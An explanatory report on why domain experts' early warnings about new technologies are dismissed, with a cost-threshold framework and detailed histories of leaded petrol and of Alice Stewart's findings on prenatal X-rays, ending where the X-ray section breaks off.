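# Why early warnings from domain experts about new technologies go unheeded

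## What counts as an early warning, and when is it worth acting on

Specialists often warn about new technologies before anyone has measured the harm. A toxicologist expects a fuel additive to poison people, or a doctor expects a drug to injure them, and companies and governments have to decide what to do with little evidence. Some of these warnings led to tests or bans, some got no useful answer for decades, and some turned out to be wrong.

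Leaded petrol went on sale in the United States in 1923, and at a hearing in 1925 many experts warned that the lead would damage people's health. Sales continued and spread abroad. The United Nations' environment programme, UNEP, announced the end of leaded petrol for road vehicles only in 2021, when Algeria became the last country to give it up. The sleeping pill thalidomide, by contrast, never reached the American market. Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration, refused to approve it. According to the FDA, she found the company's evidence inadequate.

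The warning about leaded petrol was better founded than Kelsey's about thalidomide, yet it went unheeded. People had recognised lead as a nerve poison since Roman times, according to *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013), the European Environment Agency's collection of case histories. Kelsey was holding thalidomide back about a year before researchers in Germany and Australia linked it to birth defects. One difference between the cases is which side had the burden of proof under the rules, written or unwritten. Kelsey could wait for the company to show that thalidomide was safe, while the critics of leaded petrol had to show that it was harmful.

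### The terms

In this report, an early warning is a specialist's public or formal statement that a technology will or may cause a specific harm, made before direct evidence of that harm is widely accepted. The harm has to be specific because later evidence could not show whether a general unease was right or wrong.

A speculative warning is an early warning that rests on mechanism, analogy or professional judgement, with no cases or measurements yet. In 1898 Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector quoted in the first volume of the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001), reported that asbestos dust looked jagged and glass-like under the microscope and that breathing it had proved injurious, "as might have been expected". Her warning came a century before the British government decided to ban white asbestos, but it wasn't speculative, because she could point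 to harm already done. The 1974 warning that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy ozone was speculative, because the chemists who made it had a mechanism but no measured loss of ozone.

An outside specialist is an expert in the type of harm, for instance in medicine or atmospheric chemistry, who neither builds nor sells the technology. A warning counts as heeded if it led the company or authority addressed to test, restrict or change the technology before the harm was established, even if the tests found nothing. It counts as dismissed if those who could have acted rejected it or left it unanswered. One authority may dismiss a warning that another heeds. A false alarm is a warning of a harm that later evidence shows to be absent or negligible. A warning doesn't count as a false alarm while scientists still dispute the harm.

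Scoring a case takes five facts: who gave the warning, whom they addressed, on what grounds, what the recipient did, and how soon.

### Four outcomes and a threshold

The harm is real or it isn't, and the recipient heeds the warning or dismisses it. Suppose the harm would cause a loss L, and a protective step costing C would prevent a share e of that loss. The bill for each outcome is then:

| | Harm is real | Harm is absent or negligible |
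|---|---|---|
| Recipient takes the step | C, plus the loss the step fails to prevent, (1 − e) × L | C, spent for nothing |
| Recipient dismisses the warning | L, the whole loss | Nothing |

Nobody knows in advance which column they are in. If p is the probability that the harm is real, the expected bills are:

- with the step: C + p × (1 − e) × L
- without it: p × L

A protective step is worth taking when the loss it is expected to prevent, p × L × e, exceeds its cost, C, or equivalently when p exceeds C / (L × e). This ratio is the action threshold, the probability of harm above which the step is worth its cost.

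Suppose a precautionary step costs £2 million (C), the harm would cost £100 million (L), and the step would halve that loss (e = 0.5). The threshold is 2 / 50, or 4%. If a specialist's warning has a 10% chance of being right, the expected cost is £7 million with the step (2 + 5) and £10 million without it, so the step is correct even though the warning is probably wrong. A company that acted on a hundred such warnings would spend £200 million, of which £180 million would go on harms that never arrived, and would avoid losses of about £500 million. At a probability of 2%, the step is not worth taking, because the expected cost is £3 million with it and £2 million without. If the only available step were an equally effective recall costing £40 million, the probability would have to be above 80%. The same warning can therefore justify a test or a label without justifying a ban.

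Weather forecasters have used this reasoning since the 1920s. David Richardson's *Predictability and economic value* covers the simpler case where the step prevents the entire loss, so the threshold is C / L. It lists ratios from the few studies that estimated them for real decisions: 3% for raisin drying, 2–5% for orchards, 1–12% for loading aircraft fuel and 12.5% for gritting winter roads. None of these decisions involves a new technology, and a product recall can cost far more relative to the harm than gritting a road does. But they show that sensible people routinely pay to guard against things that probably won't happen.

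John Snow's pump is a case of this in public health. In September 1854 Snow, a London physician, found that nearly all of 83 people who had died of cholera around Golden Square had drunk from one pump in Broad Street, and recommended disabling it. Most relevant scientists thought cholera travelled through the air, and the Royal College of Physicians had called Snow's theory "untenable". The authorities took the handle off the next day anyway. As the European Environment Agency points out, the price of being wrong was some annoyed residents. An official who gave Snow's theory one chance in twenty could reasonably have agreed to it. (The outbreak was already declining by then, so the handle's removal probably saved fewer lives than legend has it.)

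But false alarms can cost more than C, because people who have responded to several may ignore the next warning. Roulston and Smith's *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* gives an example in which six villagers each lose an hour worth $10 to protect three sheep worth $200 apiece. The ratio is 0.1, so the boy should shout at a 10% chance of a wolf, and as many as 90% of his shouts might be false. In the fable, though, the villagers stop coming after two or three false alarms. Roulston and Smith then built a toy model in which people comply more readily when the forecaster sets a higher probability threshold for warnings. With every forecast probability equally common and precautions very cheap, this effect raised the best threshold from near zero to about 58%. For rare events and a public with little patience, however, raising the threshold cut expected costs by less than 5%, because such a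 public responds only to near-certain warnings, which are very rare.

A second complication, which seems more important for explaining dismissals, is that C and L often fall on different people. The European Environment Agency observes that the cost of prevention is usually tangible, immediate and clearly allocated, while the cost of failing to act is vaguer, later and more widely spread. In the example above, suppose the company would bear only 5 of the loss of 100 and the public would bear the rest. The company's own threshold is then 2 / (5 × 0.5), or 80%, against 4% for society as a whole. Its managers could therefore believe the specialist, calculate correctly and still reject the warning.

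The European Environment Agency's *Twelve late lessons*, a chapter of the 2001 volume, distinguishes risk, where the possible outcomes and their probabilities are known, from uncertainty, where there is no adequate basis for the probabilities, and from ignorance, where some of the outcomes are unknown. Speculative warnings mostly fall under uncertainty, so there is no adequate basis for estimating p. Under ignorance, there is no named harm to warn about. The chapter also argues that no credible method can reduce a decision's pros and cons to one figure, because the goods at stake are not measured in the same unit and the gains and losses fall on different groups.

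This is a fair objection if someone wants a precise answer, but a rough estimate of p is often enough to compare with the threshold. If the parties agree that p is between 5% and 30%, and the threshold is 4%, they don't need to settle p any further. Uncertainty about L is a bigger problem. If L could be anywhere from 20 to 200 in the same example, the threshold could be anywhere from 20% down to 2%, and the formula then mainly helps people find out what they disagree about.

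Laws tend to set thresholds in words. Sweden's 1973 chemicals law let regulators act on a scientific suspicion of risk, but required manufacturers to show safety beyond reasonable doubt. Scientists by convention accept an effect only if chance alone would produce such a result less than one time in 20, or one in 100. This limits false positives in journals but misses real effects when studies are small. A regulator who waits for that standard has chosen a demanding threshold without considering C or L. The European Environment Agency concludes that the level of proof should depend on the possible harm, the claimed benefits, the alternatives and the consequences of being wrong in either direction. It acknowledges that too much precaution is also expensive.

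### Collingridge's dilemma

The formula compares acting now with never acting, but most recipients of warnings find a third option attractive, which is to wait and see. In 1980 David Collingridge, a British historian of science, described the problem with waiting. Early on, when society could still control a technology, nobody knows enough about its harmful effects to justify doing so. But "by the time these consequences are apparent", he wrote, "control has become costly and slow". Factories, jobs and habits have grown up around the product, along with people who have a stake in keeping it.

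Over time, p becomes clearer, but C rises and part of L happens. For the warning with a 10% chance of being right, acting at once had an expected bill of 7. Suppose that waiting for proof means suffering 40 of the loss first, and that the step then costs 20 and prevents half of the remaining 60. If the harm is real, the total is 40 + 20 + 30 = 90, so the expected bill for waiting is 9 and acting at once is better. But if proof would arrive after a loss of only 5, and the step still cost 4 and prevented half of the remaining loss, the expected bill for waiting would fall to about 5.7 and waiting would be better. How quickly the harm would become visible and how fast the technology is spreading can matter as much as how likely the harm is.

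Collingridge thought control was still possible despite the dilemma. His remedies include keeping several technical options open, preferring technologies whose mistakes are easy to correct, and preventing any one technology from becoming entrenched. These remedies limit future C, which makes waiting safer. Genus and Stirling complain in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018) that later writers constantly cite the dilemma but rarely engage with the remedies.

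The record since 1980 is also better than the starkest version of the dilemma predicts. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, reviews some forty years of environmental and safety regulation and finds the tension real but often manageable. Control went best where the technology was new but the way it caused harm was familiar. A new engine still emits known pollutants, for example, and chemists can work out where those go before the engine is widely sold. In such cases, a specialist's warning can partly resolve the dilemma by providing knowledge while the technology is still easy to change. Control went worse where the causal mechanism was newly identified, where the harm depended heavily on how people responded to the technology, or where the technology was a diffuse and loosely defined capability. Warnings in those areas are harder to check and presumably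 more likely to be wrong.

### Which warnings people remember

All of this depends on how often specialists' warnings are right, and history is a poor guide to that because warnings become famous largely by coming true. Suppose specialists issue 100 warnings, 10 of them correct, and recipients dismiss half of each kind. Five disasters follow, and historians write them up. Anyone who reads the five histories will find that the specialists were right every time. They may also notice a lone expert facing a hostile industry in each, and conclude that this is what a true warning looks like. But recipients also dismissed 45 wrong warnings, and plenty of those may have fit the same pattern. The five histories are good evidence of how people come to dismiss a true warning, but they are no evidence about p.

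Successful warnings are also hard to identify, because a prevented harm leaves little evidence. Programmers spent years repairing software before the year 2000, and few serious failures followed, as one would expect whether the alarm was false or the repairs worked.

The two *Late lessons* volumes are valuable but have this problem. The European Environment Agency, an EU body that informs policymakers, wanted to learn from past hazards how to prevent or reduce future ones without stifling innovation. For the 2001 volume, it selected fourteen well-known hazards that scientists understood well enough to judge how governments had dealt with them. It asked each chapter's authors when the first credible scientific warning came, what regulators and others did or failed to do, what losses resulted and who bore them, and what lessons followed. All fourteen were what the agency calls false negatives,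 agents that authorities regarded as harmless until evidence of harm emerged.

The editors did look for false alarms. They invited industry representatives to submit examples and considered an American publication that listed about 25, but the people who had recommended it declined to submit its strongest half dozen. The European Environment Agency also discloses that most of the authors had taken part in the events they described. Their accounts are well informed, but most come from people on the side that turned out to be right. Joe Farman, for example, who wrote the chapter on CFCs, had discovered the ozone hole.

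The 2013 volume added older cases such as leaded petrol and mercury, and unsettled ones such as mobile phones and nanotechnology. Its editor chose the topics with an editorial team, an advisory board, members of the European Environment Agency's scientific committee and the Collegium Ramazzini, an academy devoted to occupational and environmental health. Outside experts reviewed the case studies. The volume also included a chapter on false positives, which the earlier volume lacked. The chapter confirmed only four of 88 alleged false positives, but this is not strong evidence that false alarms are rare, because it counted a case only if a government had regulated and the regulation later proved unnecessary. That definition left out wrong warnings that everyone ignored.

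## Leaded petrol: toxicologists overruled in 1925

Tetraethyl lead is a liquid lead compound that stops petrol engines from knocking. An engine gets more work from its fuel if it compresses the mixture of petrol and air harder before the spark, but ordinary petrol then burns too fast and the driver hears a knock. In December 1921, researchers at General Motors found that a few grams of tetraethyl lead per gallon prevented knocking. *Ethyl* (Kovarik, 2005) puts the cost at about a penny a gallon. Thomas Midgley, who ran the research, calculated in 1923 that the additive could earn about $36 million a year.

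The first warnings about leaded petrol came before it went on sale on 1 February 1923. In October 1922 the chemist William Mansfield Clark warned the US Public Health Service of "a serious menace to the public health". Making the additive had already poisoned several people, and Clark expected lead dust to hang low over busy streets. An assistant surgeon general wanted experiments. The head of the division that would have run them objected that they might take a year, and that ordinary use of the fuel would show whether it was dangerous. *A 'Gift of God'?* (Rosner and Markowitz, 1985) cites these letters from government archives, along with Midgley's reply to an enquiry from the Surgeon General in December 1922. Midgley said the question had received serious thought but admitted having "no actual experimental data".

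### The refinery deaths

General Motors then paid the US Bureau of Mines to test the exhaust. At first the company asked only that the work stay out of the press until it was finished. By June 1924 it had the right to comment on manuscripts before publication. Two months later the new Ethyl Corporation, which sold the additive for General Motors and its partners, asked to approve the manuscripts as well, and the Bureau agreed.

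In late October 1924, five of the 49 men at Standard Oil's tetraethyl lead plant in Bayway, New Jersey, died. Another 35 had tremors, hallucinations and other severe symptoms. Men had also died at plants in Dayton, Ohio, and Deepwater, New Jersey, where workers called one building "the House of the Butterflies" because so many of them hallucinated insects. Speakers at a conference the next year mentioned between 11 and 15 deaths, while Kovarik's later figures add up to at least 19. Midgley, who had spent part of the previous year recovering from lead poisoning, blamed careless workers and washed his hands in the fluid in front of reporters to show that it was safe.

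The Bureau of Mines published its preliminary findings the day after the fifth Bayway death. It called the danger of lead building up in the streets "seemingly remote". Critics, among them Alice Hamilton of Harvard, objected that the Bureau had kept its test animals in well-ventilated cages and had not let dust accumulate. New York City, Philadelphia and New Jersey banned the fuel despite the Bureau's findings.

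### What Henderson and Hamilton predicted

Nobody disputed that concentrated tetraethyl lead could kill. The companies answered that motorists would be exposed to it only in heavily diluted form, and the debate shifted to exhaust fumes.

Yandell Henderson, a Yale physiologist, had worked on war gases and car fumes. In April 1925 he told a meeting of safety engineers that "conditions will grow worse so gradually" that leaded petrol would be in nearly universal use before the public and the government noticed. Mielke quotes the speech in *Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century* (2018) and judges that the prediction came true.

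Henderson supported the prediction with a calculation based on his measurements of carbon monoxide, which made up about one part in 10,000 of the air in New York's streets. He estimated that a car burning leaded petrol would give off 1.4 milligrams of lead with every litre of carbon monoxide. Someone who breathed 4,000 to 5,000 litres of street air in ten hours would therefore take in nearly half a litre of carbon monoxide and roughly half a milligram of lead. Kobert, an authority Henderson cited, had estimated that one milligram a day would almost certainly cause distinct poisoning. Henderson conceded that the dose would be smaller if some of the lead stuck in the muffler.

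His other arguments didn't depend on the arithmetic. Painters and typesetters already carried lead in their bones, some of them about as much as they could tolerate, so a little more from the street could make many of them ill. He also thought 999 ordinary doctors in 1,000 would miss a mild case caused by inhaled lead. He had seen doctors in Danbury, Connecticut, fail to recognise mercury poisoning in hatters whose hands shook too badly to lift a glass of water.

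Hamilton, a physician, was known for a survey of Illinois industry that found more than 500 cases of lead poisoning. She argued that lead accumulates slowly and seldom causes striking symptoms, and said she knew of no lead trade, however well run, that had become entirely safe. A factory at least had a manager and a doctor, but with lead in every car, she asked, "how are you going to control the whole country?" David Edsall, also of Harvard, compared the problem to house painting, where rules and instruction had done so little that governments were starting to remove lead from paint. His colleague Joseph Aub calculated that if all American petrol contained the additive, cars would release about 50,000 tons of lead a year.

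By then, cases of poisoning supported the warning about refinery workers, but the warning about the public was closer to speculation. Nobody had shown that exhaust had poisoned a passer-by, and the experts were reasoning from a century of experience with lead dust in workshops and a few new measurements. The most worrying measurement came from the Bureau of Mines itself, which had found that the dust in its exhaust chamber was 10% lead.

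### The conference of 20 May 1925

Surgeon General Hugh Cumming opened the government's conference on the fuel by saying that he could not ban it. He said no federal law gave the Public Health Service jurisdiction over shipments of such substances between states, even if they proved harmful. The U.S. Public Health Service's *Proceedings of a Conference* (1925) also records his confidence, based on assurances he had received, that compulsion would be unnecessary. Henderson pointed out that the government would have had the power if petrol were a food. Cumming had far less power over leaded petrol than Frances Kelsey later had over thalidomide.

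Frank Howard, speaking for the Ethyl Corporation, called the additive an "apparent gift of God". He said it could make a gallon of petrol go 50% further, and perhaps eventually twice as far. He told the doctors, "We can not quite act on a remote probability", and held that only proof could justify stopping. In terms of the action threshold, Howard treated giving up the additive as a very large loss and refused to count any harm that wasn't yet certain.

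Robert Kehoe, a Cincinnati physician who had studied exposed workers for the industry, made the same case more carefully. He promised that distribution would stop "from that moment" if anyone showed an actual hazard, but said that until then nobody should discard such a useful material because of opinions. The principle that sales could continue until someone showed harm became Kehoe's rule. Several doctors present wanted the burden of proof reversed. Aub said somebody must first prove that the lead was not poisonous, and the medical director of a New York hospital that had treated 39 of the poisoned workers agreed.

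But the specialists disagreed. Henry Vaughan, president of the American Public Health Association, reported on interviews with 170 men in Detroit who had handled the fluid or the fuel for 11 months on average. Most had splashed it on themselves, and none had fallen seriously ill from it. Rosner and Markowitz conclude that most public health professionals thought it unfair to ban the fuel without definitive proof. Some had private doubts. Frederick Flinn of Columbia University, who had studied the additive for the Ethyl Corporation, wrote to an official in confidence that he was "convinced that there is some hazard".

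The conference asked Cumming to appoint a committee of experts and asked Ethyl to keep the fuel off the market until the committee reported. Ethyl had already suspended sales on 5 May, according to the committee's report, though Rosner and Markowitz date the suspension to the end of the conference. Officials and the company heeded the warning at first, but they dismissed its more important part, that the harm would be too slow for a quick test to find.

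### Were there practical alternatives?

Midgley told chemists in April 1925 that tetraethyl lead was the only available material that could prevent engine knock. Hamilton disagreed. According to a General Motors researcher who was there, she told Charles Kettering, the president of the Ethyl Corporation, during a break in the conference that thousands of things would be better than lead, and he offered her twice her salary to name one.

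Kovarik argues that Kettering himself could have named two alternatives to tetraethyl lead. One was ethanol, ordinary alcohol, which worked as well as tetraethyl lead when it made up 10–20% of the fuel. The other was benzol, a coal product that is mostly benzene. Midgley had written in 1922 that both reduced knocking. A US Commerce Department report, printed the week before the conference, described alcohol blends in routine use in about two dozen other countries. Howard told the conference that benzol blends had made up 70% of Baltimore's motor fuel in 1923. That September he wrote to Kettering that these blends reduced knocking at least as well as leaded petrol.

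The main argument against the alternatives is the quantity needed. A few grams of tetraethyl lead treated a gallon, whereas a 10% blend for the 15 billion gallons that Kettering expected the country to burn would have taken 1.5 billion gallons of alcohol. The Ford Motor Company reported that alcohol could be made for 10 to 20 cents a gallon. At that price the alcohol in each gallon of fuel would have cost between one and four cents, against a penny for lead, though it would also have replaced some petrol. One of Midgley's assistants looked into making alcohol from plant waste, but Midgley recalled him when the work seemed likely to take many months. Howard warned that benzol caused a dangerous anaemia, and benzene is now known to cause cancer. According to a 1986 textbook on lead that Kovarik quotes, nobody had yet found a cost-effective substitute.

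The claim that no alternative existed was false, and the company's own researchers knew it. It is much less certain that ethanol could have supplied the whole American market within a few years, but in 1925 it didn't have to. Ethyl had sold about 300 million gallons of leaded fuel in 27 months, roughly 1% of the consumption Kettering was projecting, and sales had already stopped. Giving up the product would therefore have been easier then than at any later time.

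### A study of 252 men

Cumming's committee had seven members, from leading medical schools and public health bodies, and about seven months. Its investigators examined 252 men, most of them in Dayton and Cincinnati:

| Group | Men |
|---|---|
| Drivers using leaded petrol | 77 |
| Drivers using unleaded petrol | 36 |
| Garage and filling-station workers handling leaded petrol | 57 |
| Garage and filling-station workers handling unleaded petrol | 21 |
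| Workers in two plants with serious exposure to lead dust | 61 |

The drivers in the first group had used leaded petrol for two years. The investigators found some damage to red blood cells but no obvious signs of lead poisoning. In January 1926, *The Use of Tetraethyl Lead Gasoline in Its Relation to Public Health* (Howell, Chesley and colleagues) concluded that there were "at present no good grounds" for prohibiting the fuel, provided the states regulated it properly.

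The investigators did not call leaded petrol safe. They wrote that they had studied few people for a short time, that widespread use might create very different conditions, and that even the slight storage of lead they had seen might eventually cause poisoning or "chronic degenerative diseases of a less obvious character". They said the investigation "must not be allowed to lapse" and asked for money from Congress to continue it. Their reservations were sensible, because a study of 134 exposed men, all working adults, could have detected a common and fairly quick illness but had little chance of finding a slow one and no chance of finding an effect on children.

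The government never carried out the follow-up, but Kehoe did, for the Ethyl Corporation. He said that since there was no evidence of immediate danger, the industry and not the public should pay for such extensive studies to continue, under the supervision of the Public Health Service. In 1928 he reported finding no evidence of a hazard. Within a few years of the committee's verdict, nearly all American petrol contained lead.

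### The case for Kehoe's rule

Kehoe later directed a laboratory at the University of Cincinnati named after Kettering, while serving as Ethyl's medical director. His position was stronger than it may sound today. He argued that people had always had some lead in their food, water and bodies. By his measurements, an adult took in about a third of a milligram a day by eating and drinking, and perhaps a twentieth as much by breathing. The body excretes lead, so someone with a steady intake eventually excretes as much as they take in. Because many substances are harmless in small amounts and poisonous in large ones, finding lead in a person's blood didn't show that it was harming them.

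He also ran experiments in which subjects ate or breathed measured amounts of lead for months, and sometimes years. This work led to thresholds of 80 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood (µg/dL) for adults and 60 for children, below which doctors expected no noticeable symptoms. The public's levels were well below both. Given this evidence, it was reasonable to ask toxicologists who wanted to restrict a useful product to identify patients it had hurt.

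In practice, though, critics had to produce evidence they could hardly get, because chemists could not reliably measure small amounts of lead. At the 1925 conference Kehoe reported finding lead in the excreta of men from Columbus, Ohio, a city he had chosen because nobody sold leaded petrol there. Aub replied that his own group found none in normal people, and Edsall concluded that Kehoe must have made a technical mistake. A colleague of Henderson's thought leaded petrol had already contaminated the whole city. Nobody at the conference could settle the disagreement, and instruments sensitive enough to do so became widely available only in the late 1960s and early 1970s, according to Mielke, Gonzales and colleagues (2022) in *Lead in Air, Soil, and Blood*.

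Estimates of the public's exposure were no better. Henderson's half a milligram implies about 110 micrograms of lead per cubic metre of air. Reid Hunt, a member of Cumming's committee, estimated 0.02 micrograms, which he called very tentative. He relied on a test by Ethyl's laboratory in which 70% of the lead seemed to stay in the engine. In the early 1970s, levels above 2 micrograms were common in American cities. The comparison is rough because traffic had changed so much by then, but Henderson's estimate appears to have been far too high and Hunt's far too low.

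The industry concerned also paid for most of the research. One Public Health Service official remarked that it was extremely unusual for a single small group to do all the work on a medical question. When Randolph Byers reported in 1943 that 20 children with lead poisoning had behaviour problems, lead industry officials offered him research money and, after he refused it, threatened to sue. The industry had friends at the journals too. In 1925 the *American Journal of Public Health* ran an unsigned editorial that spoke of leaded petrol's "complete safety". Its author, Emery Hayhurst, was a respected Ohio health official and a member of the journal's editorial committee. He was also an undisclosed consultant to the Ethyl Corporation, as Rosner (2026) recounts. (Rosner testifies for plaintiffs in pollution lawsuits, but the article he wrote with Markowitz cites a letter in which Hayhurst signed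 himself as Ethyl's consultant.)

The commercial success of leaded petrol made the rule even harder to satisfy. Researchers need unexposed people for comparison to detect a subtle harm, and by the 1970s virtually every American child had a blood lead level above 10 µg/dL. Bridbord and Hanson (2009), in *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation to Remove Lead*, point out that scientists could not have identified the effects of lower levels until the phase-out had begun.

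### Patterson, Needleman and the phase-out

The first serious challenge to Kehoe came from Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology who had been trying to date the Earth from the tiny amounts of lead that uranium leaves behind as it decays. Lead from the air, his clothing and his hair kept contaminating his samples, so he built an exceptionally clean laboratory. He then realised that earlier researchers had mistaken this contamination for the natural background. In 1965 he reported that the atmosphere of the northern hemisphere held about 1,000 times its natural amount of lead. Polar ice and deep-sea sediments later confirmed that the increase was recent and man-made.

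Kehoe reviewed the paper, called Patterson "woefully ignorant" and recommended publishing it so that others could demolish it, but they couldn't. Kehoe had probably been right in 1925 that ordinary people carried lead in their bodies, but wrong to infer that it was natural. However, Patterson had not shown that these amounts hurt anyone, and Kehoe's threshold still stood.

Herbert Needleman, a psychiatrist, challenged the threshold by looking for harm in children who had no symptoms a doctor would have noticed. A blood test shows recent exposure, but teeth store lead for years, so his team collected milk teeth from about 2,500 schoolchildren. In 1979 he reported that children with more lead in their teeth did worse at school, even after allowing for family background and other differences. A scientist working with the lead industry accused Needleman of manipulating data, and lawyers for Ethyl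 prompted a second inquiry in 1991. Both inquiries cleared him, and later studies confirmed his findings.

The regulation came before this proof. The Clean Air Act of 1970 gave the new Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) the authority that Cumming had lacked. Bridbord and Hanson, who drafted the rule as young EPA employees, first proposed a limit in February 1972, on the grounds that lead in city air raised the level of lead in people's blood. Critics showed that the data linking the two were weak. The EPA then asked scientists for newer evidence and turned to a different route of exposure, in which lead from exhausts settles as dust and young children swallow it. This also answered one of Kehoe's better arguments, that people inhale very little lead compared with what they eat. The agency chose not to rely on Patterson's work, because a successful attack on one famous scientist might have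 defeated the rule.

Even then, the federal health department maintained there was "no firm evidence" of harm to the general public. The EPA issued the rule in December 1973 under a court deadline. Ethyl sued, and three judges set the rule aside, but in March 1976 the full appeals court restored it and held that the law let the agency act without proof of actual harm. Kehoe's rule had thus lost its legal force three years before Needleman published. Lead ruins the catalytic converters that carmakers had meanwhile adopted, so new cars needed unleaded petrol in any case. The health rule sped up the change by covering older cars. Industry witnesses had warned that as many as 50 refineries might not survive the rule, but only one closed, and it was small and old.

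American petrol averaged 2.2 grams of lead per gallon in 1973. The limit fell to 0.1 grams in 1986, and the United States banned leaded fuel for road vehicles in 1996. By Kovarik's figures, average blood lead among children under six fell from 16.5 µg/dL in the mid-1970s to 3.6 by 1996. *Relation of blood lead levels and lead in gasoline* (Angrand, Collins and colleagues, 2022) reports a steeper fall in mean American blood lead, of more than 90% between 1976 and 1995. It also reports that nearly 80% of children aged one to five had at least 10 µg/dL in the late 1970s, compared with less than 5% in the early 1990s.

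The removal of lead from petrol was not the only reason blood lead levels fell, because the United States also took lead out of paint and plumbing during those years. In Christchurch, New Zealand, blood levels fell between 1978 and 1984 while the lead in petrol stayed the same. But an earlier analysis of 17 studies on five continents, which Angrand and colleagues extended, found that blood lead fell closely in line with petrol lead, with a median correlation of 0.94.

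As blood lead levels dropped, researchers could see effects they had missed before, and American health authorities kept lowering the level at which they considered a child at risk, from 40 µg/dL in 1972 to 25 in 1985, 15 in 1990 and 10 soon afterwards. Scientists now think that no amount of lead is safe. Henderson and Hamilton were right that the harm would spread widely and that doctors would fail to see it, but they had worried most about garage workers, drivers and people in busy streets, and said little about children, who turned out to be the main victims. Some of the lead is still around. London air sampled from 2014 to 2018, more than a decade after Britain had stopped selling leaded petrol, contained lead that matched the city's road dust and topsoil.

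## X-rays in pregnancy: a warning rejected by other doctors

In the mid-1950s British doctors X-rayed roughly one pregnant woman in ten, usually in the last three months, to look for twins, see how the baby was lying or measure the mother's pelvis. In 1956 Alice Stewart, a physician at Oxford, reported that children exposed to these X-rays in the womb seemed about twice as likely to die of cancer. Many of her colleagues did not believe her. The resistance came mainly from within medicine, because this case had no equivalent of the Ethyl Corporation, which had a product to defend and controlled most of the research budget.

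### Asking the mothers

Stewart ran a small social medicine unit, which the university had downgraded from a department after its professor died in 1950. According to the Royal College of Physicians (2018), she and two colleagues chose to study childhood leukaemia partly in the hope that success would win the university's support. The disease was rare but becoming more common, and Stewart's goddaughter had died of it at three. Children between two and four seemed especially susceptible, which made Stewart suspect a cause before birth. She thought mothers might remember something their doctors had forgotten. The Medical Research Council's leukaemia committee refused to pay for the study, so she raised £1,000 from a charity and spent most of it on train fares to visit all 203 local health departments in England and ask for help with the interviews.

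Fewer than 700 British children a year died of cancer before the age of ten, so following healthy children until some fell ill would have taken an enormous study. Stewart instead ran a case-control study, starting with children who had already died of cancer. In this kind of study, researchers compare people who have a disease (the cases) with similar people who don't (the controls), and ask how many in each group had some earlier exposure. Because the researchers choose how many sick people to include, they can't calculate the risk of disease directly. But they can divide the odds of exposure among the cases by the odds among the controls. For a rare disease, this odds ratio is close to the relative risk, which is the risk of disease in exposed people divided by the risk in unexposed people.

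*Survey of Childhood Malignancies* (Stewart and Barber, 1962) reports that the team paired each dead child with a living control of the same sex and almost the same birth date from the local birth register. If the control's family had moved away, the interviewer went to the next name on a list of five. Wherever possible, the same doctor interviewed both mothers.

Stewart later recalled that the first 35 pairs already showed three X-rays among the dead children for every one among the living. Her letter to the *Lancet* in September 1956 covered 547 pairs. Wakeford (2008), in *Childhood Leukaemia Following Antenatal or Postnatal Exposure to X-rays for Diagnostic Purposes*, reproduces its figures for leukaemia and for other cancers, which add up as follows:

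| X-rays of the mother during the pregnancy | Children who died of cancer | Living controls |
|---|---|---|
| Abdomen | 85 | 45 |
| Another part of the body | 58 | 55 |
| None | 404 | 447 |

The odds ratio for abdominal X-rays is (85 × 447) / (45 × 404), or about 2.1. The full paper, *A Survey of Childhood Malignancies* (Stewart, Webb and Hewitt, 1958), appeared in the *British Medical Journal* and covered deaths from 1953 to 1955. In the 1,299 pairs with usable X-ray histories, 178 of the children who died and 93 of the controls had been exposed, an odds ratio of 2.06. Cancer killed about 12 in 10,000 British children before they turned 16, so doubling that risk would mean roughly one extra death for every 900 children exposed.

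Stewart based her warning on hundreds of cases, but she lacked an accepted mechanism. Most experts believed that radiation caused cancer only above a threshold, at doses large enough to damage tissue visibly, and a diagnostic X-ray delivered far less.

### Memory and sick pregnancies

The critics' main objection was recall bias. A mother whose child has died may search her memory of the pregnancy more thoroughly than the mother of a healthy child. If bereaved mothers remember more of their X-rays, or imagine some, a case-control study will show a link even where none exists. The interviewers also knew which mothers had lost a child, and might have questioned them more closely.

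If both groups really had 178 X-rays and the bereaved mothers forgot none, the other mothers must have forgotten 85 of theirs, or nearly half. In the 1956 figures, the two groups reported almost equal numbers of chest and limb X-rays (58 against 55), which suggests that the bereaved mothers didn't remember more X-rays in general. Faulty memory remains possible, because a bereaved mother might dwell on an X-ray of her womb more than on one of her chest.

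Stewart's team also looked for hospital and clinic records to check the mothers' reports. Over the whole survey, the records confirmed 64% of the reports and contradicted 5%, with the same percentages for cases and controls (Mole, 1990, *Childhood cancer after prenatal exposure to diagnostic X-ray examinations in Britain*). For many of the rest, the records were missing. The checks were less complete for the earliest deaths, so critics had better grounds for doubt in 1958 than in 1970.

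The other objection was that doctors might have X-rayed pregnancies that were already going wrong. If an illness in the mother led to both an X-ray and cancer in the child, X-rays would be associated with childhood cancer even if they were harmless. Perfect memories could not rule this out, and in the 1950s nobody had a good answer to it.

Other researchers ran their own comparisons for leukaemia. Wakeford lists six from before 1962:

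| Study | X-rayed cases / all cases | Relative risk | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norway, 1957 | 5 / 55 | 0.59 | 0.18–1.93 |
| California, 1958 | 40 / 150 | 1.60 | 1.00–2.57 |
| New York, 1959 | 3 / 65 | 0.92 | 0.25–3.36 |
| Louisiana, 1959 | 21 / 78 | 1.71 | 0.96–3.06 |
| Los Angeles, 1959 | 66 / 251 | 1.23 | 0.82–1.85 |
| New York, 1961 | 4 / 77 | 0.72 | 0.22–2.34 |

The six studies split evenly, three for Stewart and three against, but a simple count is misleading because the three against her had only 12 X-rayed cases between them. Their confidence intervals (the ranges of true risk that fit the data reasonably well) run from a large protective effect to about a doubling of risk or more. All six intervals include 1.49, the figure Stewart's survey eventually reached for leukaemia.

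### The null result of 1960

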